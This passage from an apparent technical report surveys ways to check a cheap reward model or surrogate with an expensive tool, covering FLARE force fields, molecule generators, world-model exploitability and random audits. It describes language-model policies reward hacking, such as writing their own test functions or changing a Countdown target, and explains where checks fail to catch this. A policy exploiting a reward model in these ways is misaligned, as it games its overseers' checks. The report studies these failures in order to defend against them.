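A test with parts of the method removed is more informative about ensembles. The ordinary learner visited traps 16.2 times in the final evaluation. Discounting by the ensemble's spread alone reduced this to 4 visits, and adding the annotators' spread reduced it to about 0. Singha suggests that the ensemble alone did worse because its members may reach "spurious agreement", meaning that they share an error. The annotators' spread helped because it came from a different source and, in this simulation, happened to mark the traps.

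Evidence from language models is mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the plain mean and the mean minus the spread, although subtracting the spread did slightly better with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. By contrast, Afrin and Shihab report that a study by Coste and colleagues found conservative ways of combining scores substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the training labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this study used synthetic labels, and their own experiments with human preferences made them more pessimistic about what ensembles can prevent.

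## Simulators called when a learned surrogate is unsure

Escalating when a model is uncertain has a longer and more successful record in materials science than in language model training. The fast model there is a *surrogate*, trained to approximate a slow simulation, and the tool is the simulation itself. To simulate a material, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats, often a million times or more. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but can take over a minute per step for just 31 atoms. A *force field* estimates the forces from the atoms' positions in a fraction of that time.

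An *on-the-fly* force field learns while the simulation runs. It predicts the forces at each step, and DFT runs only when a prediction is too uncertain. The force field then trains on the DFT results, so it is less likely to need another DFT call for similar arrangements of atoms. Most of the reward models described above, by contrast, stay fixed while the policy trains.

### How FLARE decides when to run DFT

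*On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) introduced FLARE. Its force field is a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Xu's router approximates. The force field compares an atom's surroundings with those in its training data, using the distances within pairs and triples of nearby atoms.

1. DFT calculates the forces in the starting structure, and the Gaussian process learns from some of its atoms.
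2. The Gaussian process predicts three force components for each atom, with an uncertainty σ for each component.
3. If every σ is below the threshold, the atoms move under the predicted forces, and the loop returns to step 2.
4. If any σ exceeds the threshold, DFT runs on the whole structure. The forces on the atoms with the most uncertain predictions join the training data, and the model refits its settings.

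A structure of 32 atoms has 96 force components, and one doubtful component is enough to trigger DFT. The uncertainty of a component is given by

σ² = k(ρ, ρ) − **k**ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ **k**

Here ρ is the atom's surroundings, and k(ρ, ρ) is the squared uncertainty the model would have with no relevant training data. The vector **k** contains the similarity of ρ to each training example, and the matrix K contains the similarities between the examples. The second term subtracts more as ρ more closely resembles the examples.

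The remaining quantity, σₙ, estimates the error that more data cannot remove. It serves as the aleatoric uncertainty, though it comes mainly from the model's simplifications, such as ignoring distant atoms, rather than from noisy labels. FLARE sets the threshold at σₙ or 2σₙ, so DFT runs when a lack of data may add more error than the model would make even with more data.

Calculating the uncertainty σ adds little time. In a timing test, Vandermause and colleagues found that predicting one force component took 10.9 milliseconds without σ and 11.4 milliseconds with it.

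### Few calls and small errors

In one run, Vandermause and colleagues simulated an aluminium crystal for 10 picoseconds and melted it halfway through. FLARE called DFT often during the first 30 or so steps, then rarely, then often again just after the crystal melted. It made fewer than 100 calls in total.

A longer run simulated aluminium with one atom missing for a nanosecond. It took 68.8 hours, which was over 300 times faster than running DFT at every step, and it made no DFT calls after about the first 400 picoseconds. That speed-up implies about a million steps of roughly one femtosecond each. If the melting run used steps of the same length, it called DFT on less than 1% of them. A run on silver iodide made 39 calls in 15 picoseconds, or about 0.3% of steps. By comparison, Xu's router sent 9% to 18% of pairs to the stronger judge during training.

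To test accuracy on other materials, Vandermause and colleagues used each trained force field in a separate simulation and ran DFT on ten evenly spaced frames. The last column gives the typical force error divided by the 95th percentile of the force components.

| Material | DFT calls in training | Atoms added per call | Relative force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 107 | 1 | 5.6% |
| Silicon | 133 | 5 | 5.0% |
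| Aluminium oxide | 16 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Nickel titanium | 18 | 10 | 10.4% |
| Boron nitride | 237 | 1 | 2.9% |

Nickel titanium had the looser threshold of 2σₙ, which saved calls and may have contributed to its larger error. The frames were chosen by time, not by uncertainty, so the test can detect errors in predictions that the gate would have accepted. However, an average over ten frames could easily miss a rare, large error.

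Applied to 10,976 atoms, the silver iodide force field predicted that silver ions start to move freely between 400 and 450 kelvin, which is consistent with the transition measured in the laboratory at 420 kelvin.

### How well the uncertainty tracks the error

A force field's uncertainty estimate may not track its errors. Vandermause and colleagues describe an earlier on-the-fly method, by Li, Kermode and De Vita, that had to run DFT to measure its model's error because the model's own uncertainty did not correlate with that error.

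FLARE's uncertainty did better. In one test, Vandermause and colleagues trained the model on a single aluminium structure with atoms displaced by up to 5% of the crystal's repeat distance, then tested it on structures with displacements of 1% to 50%. Above 5%, the average σ rose past σₙ, as it should. At large displacements, however, σ substantially underestimated the error, because σ² can never exceed k(ρ, ρ) and had nearly reached that limit by 20%.

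This underestimate has little effect on escalation, because σ is already above the threshold and DFT would run anyway. It would matter more for a method like Singha's, which discounts uncertain rewards.

For an alloy of five metals, training a model on the atoms with the most uncertain predictions also led to lower errors than training on random atoms. Gleave and Irving found no such benefit when they used ensemble disagreement to choose human-labeled examples.

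One likely reason for the difference is that forces change smoothly with position. For fixed settings, σ is calculated from positions alone, not forces, so it measures only unfamiliarity, like the uncertainty in Xu's router. That is usually good enough for atoms, because an arrangement very close to a known one has nearly the same forces. In text, however, changing 5,984 to 5,884 barely alters a solution's wording but makes it wrong, so a wrong answer can look entirely familiar.

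FLARE's threshold has weaknesses too. In the silver iodide run, Vandermause and colleagues raised the temperature at 5 picoseconds, but the next DFT call came more than 1 picosecond later, after about 1,100 steps. They attribute the delay partly to the looser threshold. The threshold also rises with σₙ, which increased sharply when the aluminium melted because liquids are harder to model. That saves DFT calls, but it would be risky for a reward model, because a policy that moved towards outputs that were hard to score would raise the threshold for checking them. One way to limit this is to stop adjusting the threshold. *Stability, mechanisms and kinetics of emergence of Au surface reconstructions* (2023), a study of gold surfaces that used FLARE, set the threshold to 0.01 in most cases and refitted the model's settings only until the 20th DFT call.

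### From following a surrogate to optimising against it

Suppose a surrogate confidently overrates one in 1,000 arrangements of atoms. A simulation that passes through 10,000 typical arrangements encounters about ten of these errors, so about 99.9% of its steps are unaffected. Now suppose a program uses the same surrogate to score 10,000 candidates and keeps the top ten. If ten are again overrated and they score higher than all the others, all ten it keeps are wrong.

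In a physical simulation, atoms tend to settle where the surrogate predicts low energy, so an error that creates a false low-energy arrangement could trap them. But the simulation reaches that arrangement only if it lies along the atoms' path, whereas an optimiser searches widely for high scores. FLARE's low escalation rate and small errors are therefore poor evidence that the same kind of gate would work for a policy in training.

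### Do molecule generators exploit their scorers?

Drug designers use surrogates in this second way. A *generator* proposes molecules, a learned property model predicts whether each one would act on a biological target, and the generator shifts towards molecules with high scores. The generator corresponds to the policy and the property model to the reward model. The tool would be a laboratory test, which requires making the molecule first.

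Renz et al. (2019) warned in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* that generators can fail in ways that the usual metrics don't detect. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe and repeat that paper's main experiment on scoring in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. The experiment used three public datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, each covering one target. Renz et al. split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers. The first was trained on one half and supplied the score that the generator optimised. A "model control" was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and a "data control" was trained on the other half. The controls scored the generated molecules but did not influence the generator.

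All three classifiers were random forests, and the score was the share of a forest's decision trees that predicted "active". With each of three generators, the optimised score rose while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of one classifier and its training data. They suggested stopping the optimisation when the control scores stop rising.

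Langevin and colleagues objected that the classifiers might have disagreed about high-scoring molecules from the start. They held out 10% of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules and scored them all with classifiers trained on the rest. Even without a generator, the gap between the optimised score and the data control grew with the score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. On the EGFR dataset, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first classifier and below 0.2 on the data control.

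The original experiment therefore shows exploitation only if the control score is lower than the held-out molecules predict. For example, if a generator raises the average optimised score on EGFR from 0.1 to 0.55, the data control score should end up below 0.2 even if the generator produces only ordinary molecules like those in the dataset. Langevin and colleagues calculated the range in which 95% of control scores should fall at each stage of optimisation, and the observed scores did not drop below it.

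They then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For the first, they paired similar molecules that act or fail to act on a target called ALDH1 and split each pair between the two halves. For the second, they kept one of the original datasets, JAK2, but used forests with more trees and at least three molecules per leaf, which makes individual examples harder to fit. The same generators now produced no major gap between the optimised and control scores.

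### Which reading the data support

Langevin and colleagues show that the gap is not by itself evidence of exploitation. Their data do not establish their stronger claim, that exploitation does not explain the gap. Their results section also makes this claim, but it says more cautiously elsewhere that they cannot rule out that prior disagreement fully explains the gap, and that exploitation remains possible. The held-out comparison also lacks data at high scores, where it matters most. No held-out EGFR molecule scored above about 0.6, so generated molecules that scored higher have no direct reference.

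The second experiment changed two things at once. The classifiers agreed better, and the generators started from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from ChEMBL, the large public database from which the original datasets came. Langevin and colleagues defend the new starting point on the grounds that starting elsewhere builds in a shift away from the classifiers' training data. But a policy in a long training run also moves away from that data, so the result is most reassuring for optimisation that stays close to the training data.

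Choosing high-scoring molecules favours those the classifier overrates, whether the errors were already there or the generator found new ones. But the remedy depends on which reading is right. Before training, a developer can find errors already present in held-out data by comparing classifiers on the highest-scoring examples, whereas only checks on the generated molecules will reveal new errors uncovered by optimisation.

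Like the members of any ensemble, control classifiers can also all be wrong together. In the second experiment, the control scores kept up with the optimised score, yet one generator still produced implausible molecules, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. This is partly specification error, because the classifiers predicted only activity on the target, not whether a molecule would make a usable drug. Neither experiment tested a generated molecule in a laboratory, so the results can't show how many activity predictions were wrong.

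In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) used a neural network as a simulated laboratory test and treated its results as ground truth. They trained property models on a small sample of those results, then optimised molecules against the models. Many of the selected molecules failed the simulated test, even when the property models had excellent estimated performance. Although the ground truth was artificial, this is better evidence about real errors than a comparison between classifiers, and it suggests that high accuracy measured before optimisation offers limited protection against such errors.

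### When a world model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes up the general question of when optimising against a learned simulator can go wrong. A *world model* is a surrogate for an environment: given a state and an action, it predicts the next state. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true environment, with later rewards counting for less, and let J′(π) be the same quantity under the world model. The world model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

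J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

For example, a simulator that underestimates how slippery a floor is might rank a fast robot above a careful one, when the careful one does better on the real floor.

The main theorem implies that such reversals are almost unavoidable. It applies when the set of policies includes at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities, and when the policies don't all earn the same reward under either the environment or the world model. The world model is then exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true environment does.

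The proof compares the small changes to a policy that raise each of the two values. If the directions of steepest increase differ at some policy, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the two values rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose reward is within any fixed distance of the best.

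The same argument applies to reward functions, where it recovers an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues. It also applies to escalation, because the reward model's score where it is confident and the tool's verdict elsewhere together make up one reward function. Unless that function ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, it will put some pair of policies in the wrong order.

The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. It also may not strictly cover language models, because it requires that the probability of every word in every context can be adjusted independently, and a language model's weights don't allow this.

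### How far ahead a world model can be trusted

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a tolerance ε. A world model is ε-exploitable only if the two rankings disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε each. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the world model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the greatest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of outcomes. The *safe horizon* is

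H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

No reversal larger than ε is possible if the policy's effective planning horizon is at most H steps, but some pairs of models have one at longer horizons.

With ε set to 1, the maximum reward for a single step, a δ of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. A δ of 0.1% gives about 33 steps, and 0.01% gives 101. Making the model ten times more accurate therefore lets the policy plan only about three times further ahead.

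Escalation can lower δ only if the gate sends the predictions with the largest errors to the simulator. If an exact simulator replaces every uncertain prediction, δ becomes the largest error among the predictions that the gate accepts. A single large error in a confident prediction can therefore keep the safe horizon short, even if the simulator corrects all the others.

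## Random checks on answers the cheap model is sure of

A gate based on uncertainty leaves large errors among confident answers unchecked. A developer can look for these errors by sending randomly chosen confident answers to the tool. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) built such random checks into an escalation rule called Selective Strong Verification (SSV), which adjusts its thresholds as the tool returns verdicts. They tested SSV on language models that weren't being trained. In training, random checks would also change which answers earn the most reward.

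### A rule with two thresholds

SSV starts from a score w between 0 and 1, the cheap model's estimate of the chance that an answer is right. It rejects answers that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the tool.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule of this shape is optimal if the score is calibrated. Suppose a tool call costs 1, accepting a wrong answer costs a, and rejecting a right one costs b. The expected costs of the three choices are

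- accept: a · (1 − w)
- reject: b · w
- check: 1

Let w be the probability that an answer is right, and let a and b be the losses from accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, measured in tool calls. The expected loss of each action is linear in w, and the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. Rejecting is better than checking if w is below 1/b, and accepting is better than checking if w is above 1 − 1/a. With a = 20 and b = 5, the system rejects below 0.20, accepts above 0.95 and checks everything in between. This is Chow's rule with a separate loss for each kind of mistake. If a and b are both less than two tool calls, checking is never worthwhile.

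A model that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not separate good answers from bad ones. Scores also have to be *sharp*, meaning that they are often close to 0 or 1. On the easier problems in the MATH dataset, the reward model's scores were on average 0.47 away from 0.5. On the hardest problems the distance fell to 0.36, so more answers needed checking.

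### How the thresholds move

The proof of optimality needs a calibrated score, but SSV does not. The developer instead sets two targets: α, the share of wrong answers that the system may accept without a check, and β, the share of right answers that it may reject without one. Whenever the tool finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold τ changes as follows:

τ ← τ + η · (1[w > τ] − α) / q

Here η is the step size, q is the probability that SSV checks this answer, and 1[w > τ] equals 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The lower threshold has a matching update for right answers, and another rule stops the two thresholds from crossing.

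With α = 5%, η = 0.05 and a 5% chance of checking a confident answer, a wrong answer in the middle region, where q = 1, lowers the threshold by 0.0025. A wrong answer caught above the threshold raises it by 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.05, or 0.95. Scores can't exceed 1, so one such catch stops all unchecked acceptances for a while, and it takes about 380 more wrong answers to bring the threshold back to its old level. A step size of 0.001 would reduce the jump to 0.019, but the threshold would adjust more slowly.

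SSV has to check some confident answers because of how it updates the upper threshold. Without random checks, every wrong answer the tool checked would be below that threshold, so the threshold could only fall. The system would then accept more and more answers unchecked, however many of them were wrong.

### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose N of the answers so far were wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, SSV has accepted at most a share α + Δ of them without a check, where

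Δ = (1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √( 2 ln(4/δ) / (qN) ) + ln(4/δ) / (3qN)

and q is now the lowest check rate. For 10,000 wrong answers, a 5% check rate, a step size of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the three terms are 0.006, 0.132 and 0.003. The slack Δ is therefore about 0.14, and a target of 5% guarantees only 19%. Reducing the slack to one percentage point would take about 1.8 million wrong answers. In practice SSV did much better than this. In the MATH runs with targets of 5% and 20%, the final error rates were within one point of the target.

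The theorem's most useful feature for training is that it makes no assumption about where the answers come from, so they may depend on past verdicts in any way. It therefore still holds when a policy learns from its rewards, as long as the policy can't predict which of its answers the system will randomly check. This is a considerable advance on the certificates in *Audit-First VAPO*, which become invalid when the policy changes.

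But the guarantee is an average over all rounds. If the system accepts 5% of 10,000 wrong answers, all 500 could use the same exploit on the same type of question. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because their rule uses only the score, not the question or answer.

The invented example at the start of the report suggests how much such a cap could help. In that example, honest attempts earned 0.60 on average and confident errors earned 0.95. Suppose SSV accepts exactly 5% of all wrong answers unchecked, all of them confident errors. When confident errors are 1% of outputs, the cap has no effect, because honest attempts produce enough wrong answers that 5% of the total covers every confident error. As confident errors spread, SSV has to check more of them. At about 3% of outputs, it accepts only 63% of them unchecked, so their average reward falls to 0.60, the same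 as for honest attempts, and they stop spreading. If SSV accepted wrong answers at the guaranteed limit of 19% instead of the 5% target, the spread would stop at about 15% of outputs.

### Results on maths and Sudoku

In the maths experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions, DeepSeek-Chat scored them, and GPT-4o, the expensive check, compared the final answer with the reference. In the Sudoku experiments, GPT-4o-mini proposed one move at a time on a four-by-four grid, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program compared moves with the known solution.

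| Rule for Sudoku moves | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With targets of 1%, SSV solved almost as many puzzles as checking every move, with 46% fewer checks. Tightening the targets to 0.1% raised the number of checks to 3.31 but did not increase the number of puzzles solved. The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks for the full version.

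The model that wrote the answers stayed fixed throughout these experiments, so it could not learn to exploit the cheap score. The theorem covers an adaptive policy, but nobody has measured how SSV would affect training such a policy.

### If a failed check only sets the reward to zero

The simplest way to use random checks in training is to replace the reward with the tool's verdict whenever a check happens. A confident error then earns 0 if the tool checks it. As in the invented example, confident errors still earn more than honest attempts when the check rate is below 37%.

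The rate of random checks needed to reverse the spread of confident errors depends on how hard the problems are. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, checking just over 5% of confident answers is enough. If they succeed 20% of the time, the developer has to check 79%, which removes most of the saving from using the reward model. A lower rate still slows the spread.

With a harsher penalty, fewer checks are enough. At a check rate of 5%, a failed check would have to lower the reward to about −6 for confident errors and honest attempts to have the same expected reward.

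### Correcting for the check rate

Instead of choosing a penalty by trial and error, a developer can calculate one. Let s be the cheap score and v the tool's verdict. An answer that the tool doesn't check earns s, and an answer that it does check earns

s + (v − s) / q

The average reward is s + q · (v − s) / q, which equals v. This holds for any positive check rate q and any reward model score s, however wrong. On average, the policy gets the same reward as if the tool had checked every answer.

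If the tool checks one answer in 20, each checked answer stands for 20, so the system multiplies the correction by 20. This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe* (1952) is the standard reference.

The drawback is that the rewards become noisy. At a check rate of 5%, a wrong answer that the cheap model scores at 0.95 gets a reward of 0.95 if it isn't checked and 0.95 − 0.95 / 0.05, or −18.05, if it is. Its average reward is 0, with a standard deviation of 4.1.

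| Check rate | Average reward for a confident error if a failed check sets it to 0 | Weighted reward when the tool catches one | Standard deviation of the weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | −94.05 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 0.90 | −18.05 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 0.76 | −3.80 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.48 | −0.95 | 0.95 |

The reward for a right answer with the same score is far less noisy, because the correction is proportional to the cheap model's mistake. The answer earns 1.95 if the tool checks it and 0.95 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. But a policy would need to produce about 190 confident errors before the noise in their average reward fell to 0.3, half the gap in average reward between them and honest attempts.

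While confident errors are rare, the noise mostly delays the first check of one. With 256 answers per update and the growth rate from the invented example, that check would more likely than not come within four updates. By then, confident errors would have grown from 1% to about 3% or 4% of outputs, and the policy would have received only high rewards for them.

### Where to spend the checks

The check rate need not be the same for every answer. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, study how to estimate an average, such as a politician's approval rating, when a model can predict every label but the budget covers only some true ones. Their estimate uses the same formula as the reward above. For each item it takes the model's prediction f, and if it bought the label Y, it adds (Y − f) / π, where π is the probability of buying that label. With n items, the variance of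 the estimated average is

( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f)² · (1/π − 1) ] ) / n

The second term is large when answers with large errors are unlikely to be checked. For a fixed budget, it is smallest when π is proportional to the expected size of the error, which is a good reason to check uncertain answers more often. But an ordinary escalation threshold sets π to zero for confident answers, and the correction is then impossible because it divides by π.

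A very small π is nearly as bad. If an answer had only a 0.1% chance of being checked because the model was confident in it, and a check found that the answer was wrong despite its score of 0.95, the reward would be about −949. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows this problem with a model trained on little data, whose poor uncertainty estimates led to some extreme sampling probabilities and a large variance.

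Zrnic and Candès warn that a model may report almost no uncertainty where its error is large. Their remedy is to mix the uncertainty rule with a uniform one:

π = (1 − m) · π_uncertainty + m · π_uniform

When labels arrive one at a time, they set m to 0.5. A developer who can check 20% of answers would then use half of those checks at random, giving every answer at least a 10% chance of being checked, and the other half on answers the cheap model is unsure about. This mixture keeps most of the benefit of escalation and leaves no group of answers that the tool never checks.

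### Clipping and group normalisation

The average stays exact only if the training algorithm uses the weighted reward unchanged, and common algorithms modify it. Cai and colleagues give the same warning about their own corrected reward, which is unbiased only before group normalisation, clipping and penalties for moving away from the original policy.

Suppose a developer keeps training stable by clipping rewards at −5, so that no penalty can be larger than 5. At a 5% check rate, the average reward for a confident error becomes 0.95 · 0.95 − 0.05 · 5, or about 0.65. That is above the 0.60 for honest attempts, so the policy again gains by producing confident errors. Clipping the gradient has a similar effect because it shrinks the updates that contain a large penalty.

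GRPO's division by the standard deviation does more damage. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers, with three right answers, two honest failures and three confident errors, all scored as in the invented example. It covers the cases where the tool catches none of the errors, one of them, or all three, as it does at a check rate of 100%.

| Answer | No error caught | One caught at a 5% check rate | Every answer checked |
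|---|---|---|---|
| Caught confident error | – | −2.47 | −0.72 |
| Uncaught confident error | +0.48 | +0.39 | – |
| Right answer | +0.59 | +0.40 | +1.21 |
| Honest failure | −1.62 | +0.25 | −0.72 |

The reward of −18.05 inflates the group's standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty to −2.47. The same reward makes every other answer look good by comparison, including the honest failures and the two errors that the tool missed. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the random checks, a confident error in this group has an advantage of about +0.33, whereas the full checking that the correction was supposed to match would give −0.72.

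*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no penalty can get around this. In a group of K answers, a normalised advantage can't go below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for eight answers. As the penalty on one of the eight grows, the advantages of the other seven each approach +0.35.

A developer can avoid this problem in two simple ways. One is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. Li and colleagues prove that this restores the exact average of the raw gradient. The other is to have the tool check whole groups at random and apply the weighting after normalisation, to the change in each advantage. With either method, the optimiser may still clip or rescale the gradient, so the average change in the policy's weights may differ from what full checking would produce.

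### Partial checks in real training runs

Li and colleagues tested these ideas on two coding tasks where the policy could cheat. On LeetCode problems, it could define its own test function, which the grader then ran. In Countdown-Code, it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could change the target instead. The cheap check passed these hacks, while a stronger check could detect them. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from policies that hacked in about a quarter of their outputs.

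In the LeetCode runs, the cheap check gave a reward of 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure. Li and colleagues had the stronger check review a random 33% of passes and gave each hack it caught a reward of −2.5. Hacks still made up 46% to 56% of outputs in the last ten steps, about the same as the 53% with no stronger check. This is largely because, at that checking rate, a hack still earns about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure, and the policy fails many problems.

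The same penalty and budget worked when Li and colleagues chose the checks differently. They checked whole groups of answers, starting with the groups in which the fewest answers had passed. Hacking fell to almost zero within about ten steps, with about half as many checks. A hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.97 for each of eight passes. Starting with the groups that have the fewest passes therefore removes the most harmful rewards first.

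The size of the penalty mattered too. When Li and colleagues gave a caught hack the same reward as an honest failure, 0.5, checking the low-pass groups worked no better than checking random ones. Even checking every pass left hacks at 21%, 1% and 8% of outputs in three runs. If a group contains only hacks and failures, this penalty gives every answer the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The reward of −2.5 is as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it, so it pushes the policy away from the hacks as strongly as a pass would have pushed it towards them.

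Setting the reward of caught hacks to zero can still be enough in some settings. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two large language models, describes a grader that set the reward to zero for agent runs with confirmed hacks before calculating the group's statistics. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of runs throughout training, but that figure excludes any hacks the grader missed, and the developers had already spent several rounds removing weaknesses from the training environments.

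On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues tested inverse-probability weighting with a check rate of 28%. Without division by the standard deviation, it reduced late hacking to below 1% in all three runs. When they included the division, 19% of outputs were still hacks. This supports the calculation above, but the evidence is weak because they ran the version with the division only once.

Even when the weighting worked, the resulting policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than policies trained by checking the low-pass groups first. A policy trained with every pass checked stayed within about two points of the low-pass method, so the correction had the right target and the loss probably came from the noise. The noise would be much worse at a check rate of 5%.

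*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a more encouraging result for random checks with a different correction. A policy with half a billion parameters had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the cheap verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were right. The corrected version used random checks to find wrong answers among those accepted and added a term to the update to make them less likely. This term excluded any component that would directly change the overall acceptance rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when the tool checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them.

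This task has one obvious exploit, supplied in the prompt, so checking a quarter of accepted answers is more than enough to find it. Both sets of experiments also used strong checks that were reliable and needed few resources. If the tool is faulty, like the flawed tests in SWE-bench, random checks pass its errors on to the policy, and weighting amplifies them.

### Searching for confident errors

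Random checks find rare errors slowly. If 1% of confident answers are wrong, a developer needs about 100 checks to find each wrong one. Researchers outside language modelling have long looked for faster ways to find such errors, which they usually call *unknown unknowns*.

*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, turned the search into a contest in which people try to find cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives the searchers more help by learning simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, then challenging people to find an example that contradicts a rule.

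In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated the choice of what to check. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it learned to tell the two apart by colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Checking the least confident predictions is a poor way to find such errors, because the classifier makes them with high confidence.

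Their method starts with all the images that the classifier confidently labels as cats.

1. It divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. It checks one image from each group.
3. It then keeps choosing the group with the best record of errors so far, plus a bonus for groups it has rarely checked.

The bonus stops the search from settling too early on the first group that contains errors. On the images, the search soon concentrated on white and brown dogs and checked few of the white cats. It did better than checking images at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the images least like the training data.

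For the method to work, confident errors must cluster together, and the available features must separate them from right answers. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without the second condition, no method can beat blind search. Clustering is a reasonable assumption for a policy in training, because the policy repeats whatever earned a reward. After a random check catches one confident error, checking similar answers could quickly show how common the exploit is. But the method was designed for a fixed collection of examples, while a policy keeps producing new ones, so a developer would still need random checks of other answers to notice the next exploit.

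A second policy could also search for errors that the reward model is confident about. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model, and another, the Auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor then reduces suspicious rewards during the main training run. This method finds confident errors before the main policy does. It protects less against exploits that the Hacker never discovered, so random checks would still be useful for testing the Auditor.

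### Retraining the cheap model on checked answers

Every tool check produces a labelled example, which a developer can use both to correct a reward and to improve the cheap model. For example, if the cheap model scored "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as correct, it would keep rewarding that claim until a random check found the right answer. Retraining the model on that example could then fix the mistake for every later answer, including those the tool never checks.

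An ordinary escalation rule supplies labels only for uncertain answers, which are not a representative sample. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers. The cheap model is unsure about 300, of which 150 are wrong, and confident about the other 700, of which 70 are wrong.

| Answers used for retraining | Number of labels | Share that are wrong | Confident errors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answers only | 300 | 50% | 0 |
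| Uncertain answers and 5% of confident ones | 335 | about 46% | 3 or 4 |
| The same, with each confident answer counted 20 times | 335 | about 22% | 3 or 4, counted as about 70 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 22% | 70 |

Retraining a reward model only on the answers it was uncertain about leaves out its confident mistakes, which are the most harmful. The training data would also contain far too high a share of wrong answers, which could make the model score right answers too low. Adding the randomly checked answers supplies the missing examples, and weighting them by the inverse of the check rate restores the right proportions on average. Zrnic and Candès use the same weights to get an unbiased estimate of a model's training loss from partly labelled data. But because there are so few confident mistakes, the estimate would vary a lot between batches, so a developer would do better to pool several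 batches.

FLARE's force field also learns only from cases where its uncertainty was high, but a language reward model needs random examples more, because the answers it misjudges can look just like those in its training data.

Retraining also changes which answers count as confident, and after one exploit is fixed, the policy may find another. Zrnic and Candès allow the model to change during data collection, and their estimates remain valid because each prediction and check rate depends only on earlier data. They also sometimes collect a label regardless of the reported uncertainty, because a model that always reports low uncertainty would otherwise leave the labeling budget unused.

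Developers still need to test the retrained model on randomly checked answers that they kept out of its training, because if they test it on answers it was trained on, it will look more accurate than it is. The test answers have to be recent, because answers from an earlier version of the policy may not contain the exploits that the current one has learned.
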